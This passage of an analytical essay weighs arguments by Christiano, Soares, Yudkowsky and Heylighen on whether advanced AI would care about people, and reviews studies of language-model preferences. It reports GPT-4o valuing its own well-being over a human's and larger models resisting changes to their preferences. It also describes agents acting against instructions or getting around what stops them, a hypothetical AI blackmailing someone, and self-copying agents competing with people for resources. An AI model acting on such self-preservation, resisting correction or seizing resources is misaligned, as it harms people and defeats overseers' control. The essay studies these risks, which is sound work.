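Christiano's main evidence is that the one intelligent species we know of is kind enough. A sample of one is small, but he argues that it avoids the usual bias of picking a trait because humans happen to have it. Predicting that AIs would love art because we do would have that bias. But any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it.

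He adds that a mind with many different desires has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose an AI has *N* independent desires, each of which controls at least a trillionth of its resources and has a probability *p* of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With invented values of one in a thousand for *p* and a thousand for *N*, the chance is 63%. A real AI's desires would not be independent, since they would all come from the same training, and this could make the chance much lower.

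Yudkowsky thinks that human kindness depended on a series of accidents. As Christiano summarises his view, our ancestors had to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact track of who was related to them or owed them something, and used their own feelings to understand other people. On this view, aliens might have had similar accidents, but an AI would not. Christiano replies that the list supports his own side, because if ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, kindness does not need one rare cause, and other minds may have causes of their own. Developers train AIs to imitate human writers, many of whom are kind, and reward them for at least appearing kind.

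He finds one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped our feelings while our ancestors were fairly stupid, and had little time to change us after we became clever. But developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often lowered the AI's score, training could eventually remove that kindness.

This exchange makes it unreasonable to be nearly certain that an AI would have no kindness. It does not show that an AI would probably have some, because humans and AIs differ in so many ways that the human example is weak evidence about AIs. Christiano himself allows that the opposing arguments might lower the chance to 50% or somewhat less.

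### Caring about a distorted version of people

Soares accepts that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. He doubts that it would find that way. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

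He also doubts that human beings are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to give every fish what it wanted, but not if the same money could turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be more likely to teach it about friendship than to fulfil its desires. We might always see something better to do with the aliens than leave them as they were, however few resources that took.

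People love dogs and spend a great deal on them, but have also bred some with such flat faces that they struggle to breathe. An AI could be just as fond of people and still breed or edit them into something it liked better.

We can add this worry to the calculation. If only a fraction *f* of the possible kinds of kindness would leave people alive and recognisable, the chance of at least one suitable desire becomes

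1 − (1 − *pf*)ᴺ

If *f* is one in a hundred, the 63% falls to 1%, so much of the disagreement is about *f*. Soares thinks *f* is tiny and most of what an AI might count as caring about people would end in their deaths. He isn't sure whether his confidence is above 90%.

Christiano's definition already rules out some distortions, since it requires trying to understand what a weak creature wants and not doing anything the creature would regard as perverse if it understood. An AI trained on human writing would have read many descriptions of what people consider perverse, so it would at least know what to avoid. That should make *f* larger than it would be for a mind picked at random. But the AI would also have to care about people's objections, which is a form of deference. An AI that was only slightly fond of people would be much safer if it also accepted their refusals.

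### What language models choose

Researchers can ask current language models to choose between outcomes, though they cannot yet test a superintelligence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders because models may be biased towards the first option.

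They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility, *μₓ*, and a spread, *σₓ*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²) )

where Φ turns the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If the utilities are equal, the probability is one half. In larger models, these numbers predicted the choices better. The largest models also rarely went round in circles, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in less than 1% of the cases sampled.

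Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed, which would be a bad trait in an AI meant to defer to people. More reassuringly, they tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

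The ratio of ten to one sounds more extreme than the choices behind it may have been. Mazeika and colleagues calculated the value of saving *N* lives from the formula

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Because the logarithm rises slowly, it takes many extra lives to make up for a small difference in *b*. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.5 for both countries, every spread is 1, and one Japanese life scores 1.15 higher than one American life. Ten American lives would then equal one Japanese life, since 0.5 ln 10 ≈ 1.15. But in a choice between saving one Japanese person and one American, the model would pick the Japanese person only about 79% of the time. That bias would still be indefensible, but it is different from giving American lives almost no value.

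### Whether the preferences are stable

Earlier researchers gave language models questionnaires designed for people and found that the answers changed with the language of the prompt or the order of the questions. Forced choices seemed more reliable because they stayed consistent across rewordings and translations. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they would also stay consistent when the task changed. Five models chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task.

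The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. Trhlik and colleagues were not surprised, because Mazeika and colleagues had reported that different models tend to rank saved lives above money and money above debt. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and human life and self-preservation were among the least stable topics. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

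Exchange rates also varied between settings, and for the typical pair of outcomes the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. We can't apply this factor directly to GPT-4o's rate of ten American lives, because Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's instead of asking how many lives would balance. Their ratio is also unstable when the second utility is close to zero, which may explain some of the largest shifts. Still, if a rate can more than double when the model switches writing tasks, it is not a fixed part of what the model values.

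The study does not establish why the answers change. The models' preferences may differ between settings, or the models may be producing the answers each audience is likely to want. Neither would be reassuring in an AI that had to protect people in every setting, including those researchers had not tested.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

A person who cares about something will usually work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They repeated the forced choices with seven models and again found consistent preferences, which correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to estimate them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular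 outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

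The models did no better work for outcomes they preferred, even when the outcomes were human lives. They were capable of better work, since asking them to try harder improved their writing. The information about the sponsor also affected them, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful. This decline may come from training to avoid helping with harmful projects, and it shows that a model's values can affect its work even if its ranking of lives does not.

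The finding makes GPT-4o's apparent preference for its own well-being less alarming, because that preference may never lead it to do anything. But it gives equal reason to doubt that a model's preference for saving lives would make it protect people. However, the tasks were short pieces of writing for an imaginary sponsor, and a model might behave differently if it could bring about the outcome itself.

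### Whether language models have drives of their own

Heylighen thinks language models have acquired preferences from people but have no drives, which would explain why the models failed to work harder for what they preferred. Unlike an animal, which has to keep itself alive, a model does nothing to restore its power supply after a failure. Developers and customers select models for being useful, not for surviving or having offspring, so he expects models to be too eager to please rather than to seek power.

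He also argues that models absorb human values whenever they learn from human writing. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing, because human authors do. If asked to design a paperclip factory, it will not suggest human flesh as a material, because it picks steps that seem plausible given the text it learned from, and using human flesh would not seem plausible. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

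His most ambitious argument is that an AI without such values could not be very intelligent. With roughly 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, chess has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, far too many to examine. The real world has many more possibilities. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to think about termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, and would never finish. Intelligent beings avoid this by using their values to decide what to ignore.

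Chess itself is a good reply to this. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every game because they can estimate which positions are promising, and these estimates have nothing to do with human morality. An AI does need some sense of what is relevant, but this sense could serve almost any goal. The AI would not have to remove every obstacle either, and it would easily notice that people who could switch it off were an obstacle.

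The argument from human writing is more convincing, and the measurements partly support it. Models generally prefer saving lives to making money, and their answers vary with the setting, as Heylighen would expect of systems that draw on many authors with different values. But models also value some lives more than others, which shows that they can pick up or develop preferences that few of those authors would defend.

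The argument is weakest for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software and other tools. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever steps led to success, even if no human author would have thought of them. Heylighen himself compares this process to natural selection, which gave animals their drives. An agent that has learned to finish its tasks may also have learned to get around whatever stops it, even if nobody rewarded it for surviving. In 2026, AI agents sometimes acted against their instructions, so the values expressed in a model's answers are not enough to predict how it will behave.

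Heylighen agrees that a model might take an unethical step towards an innocent goal, such as blackmailing a user's boss to save the user's job, though he expects training to prevent obvious cases. He also warns against letting agents copy themselves. If the copies varied, they would compete, and those best at spreading would become more common whether or not they were useful to anyone. These copies might then need electricity that people also needed, and natural selection would have given them a reason to take it.
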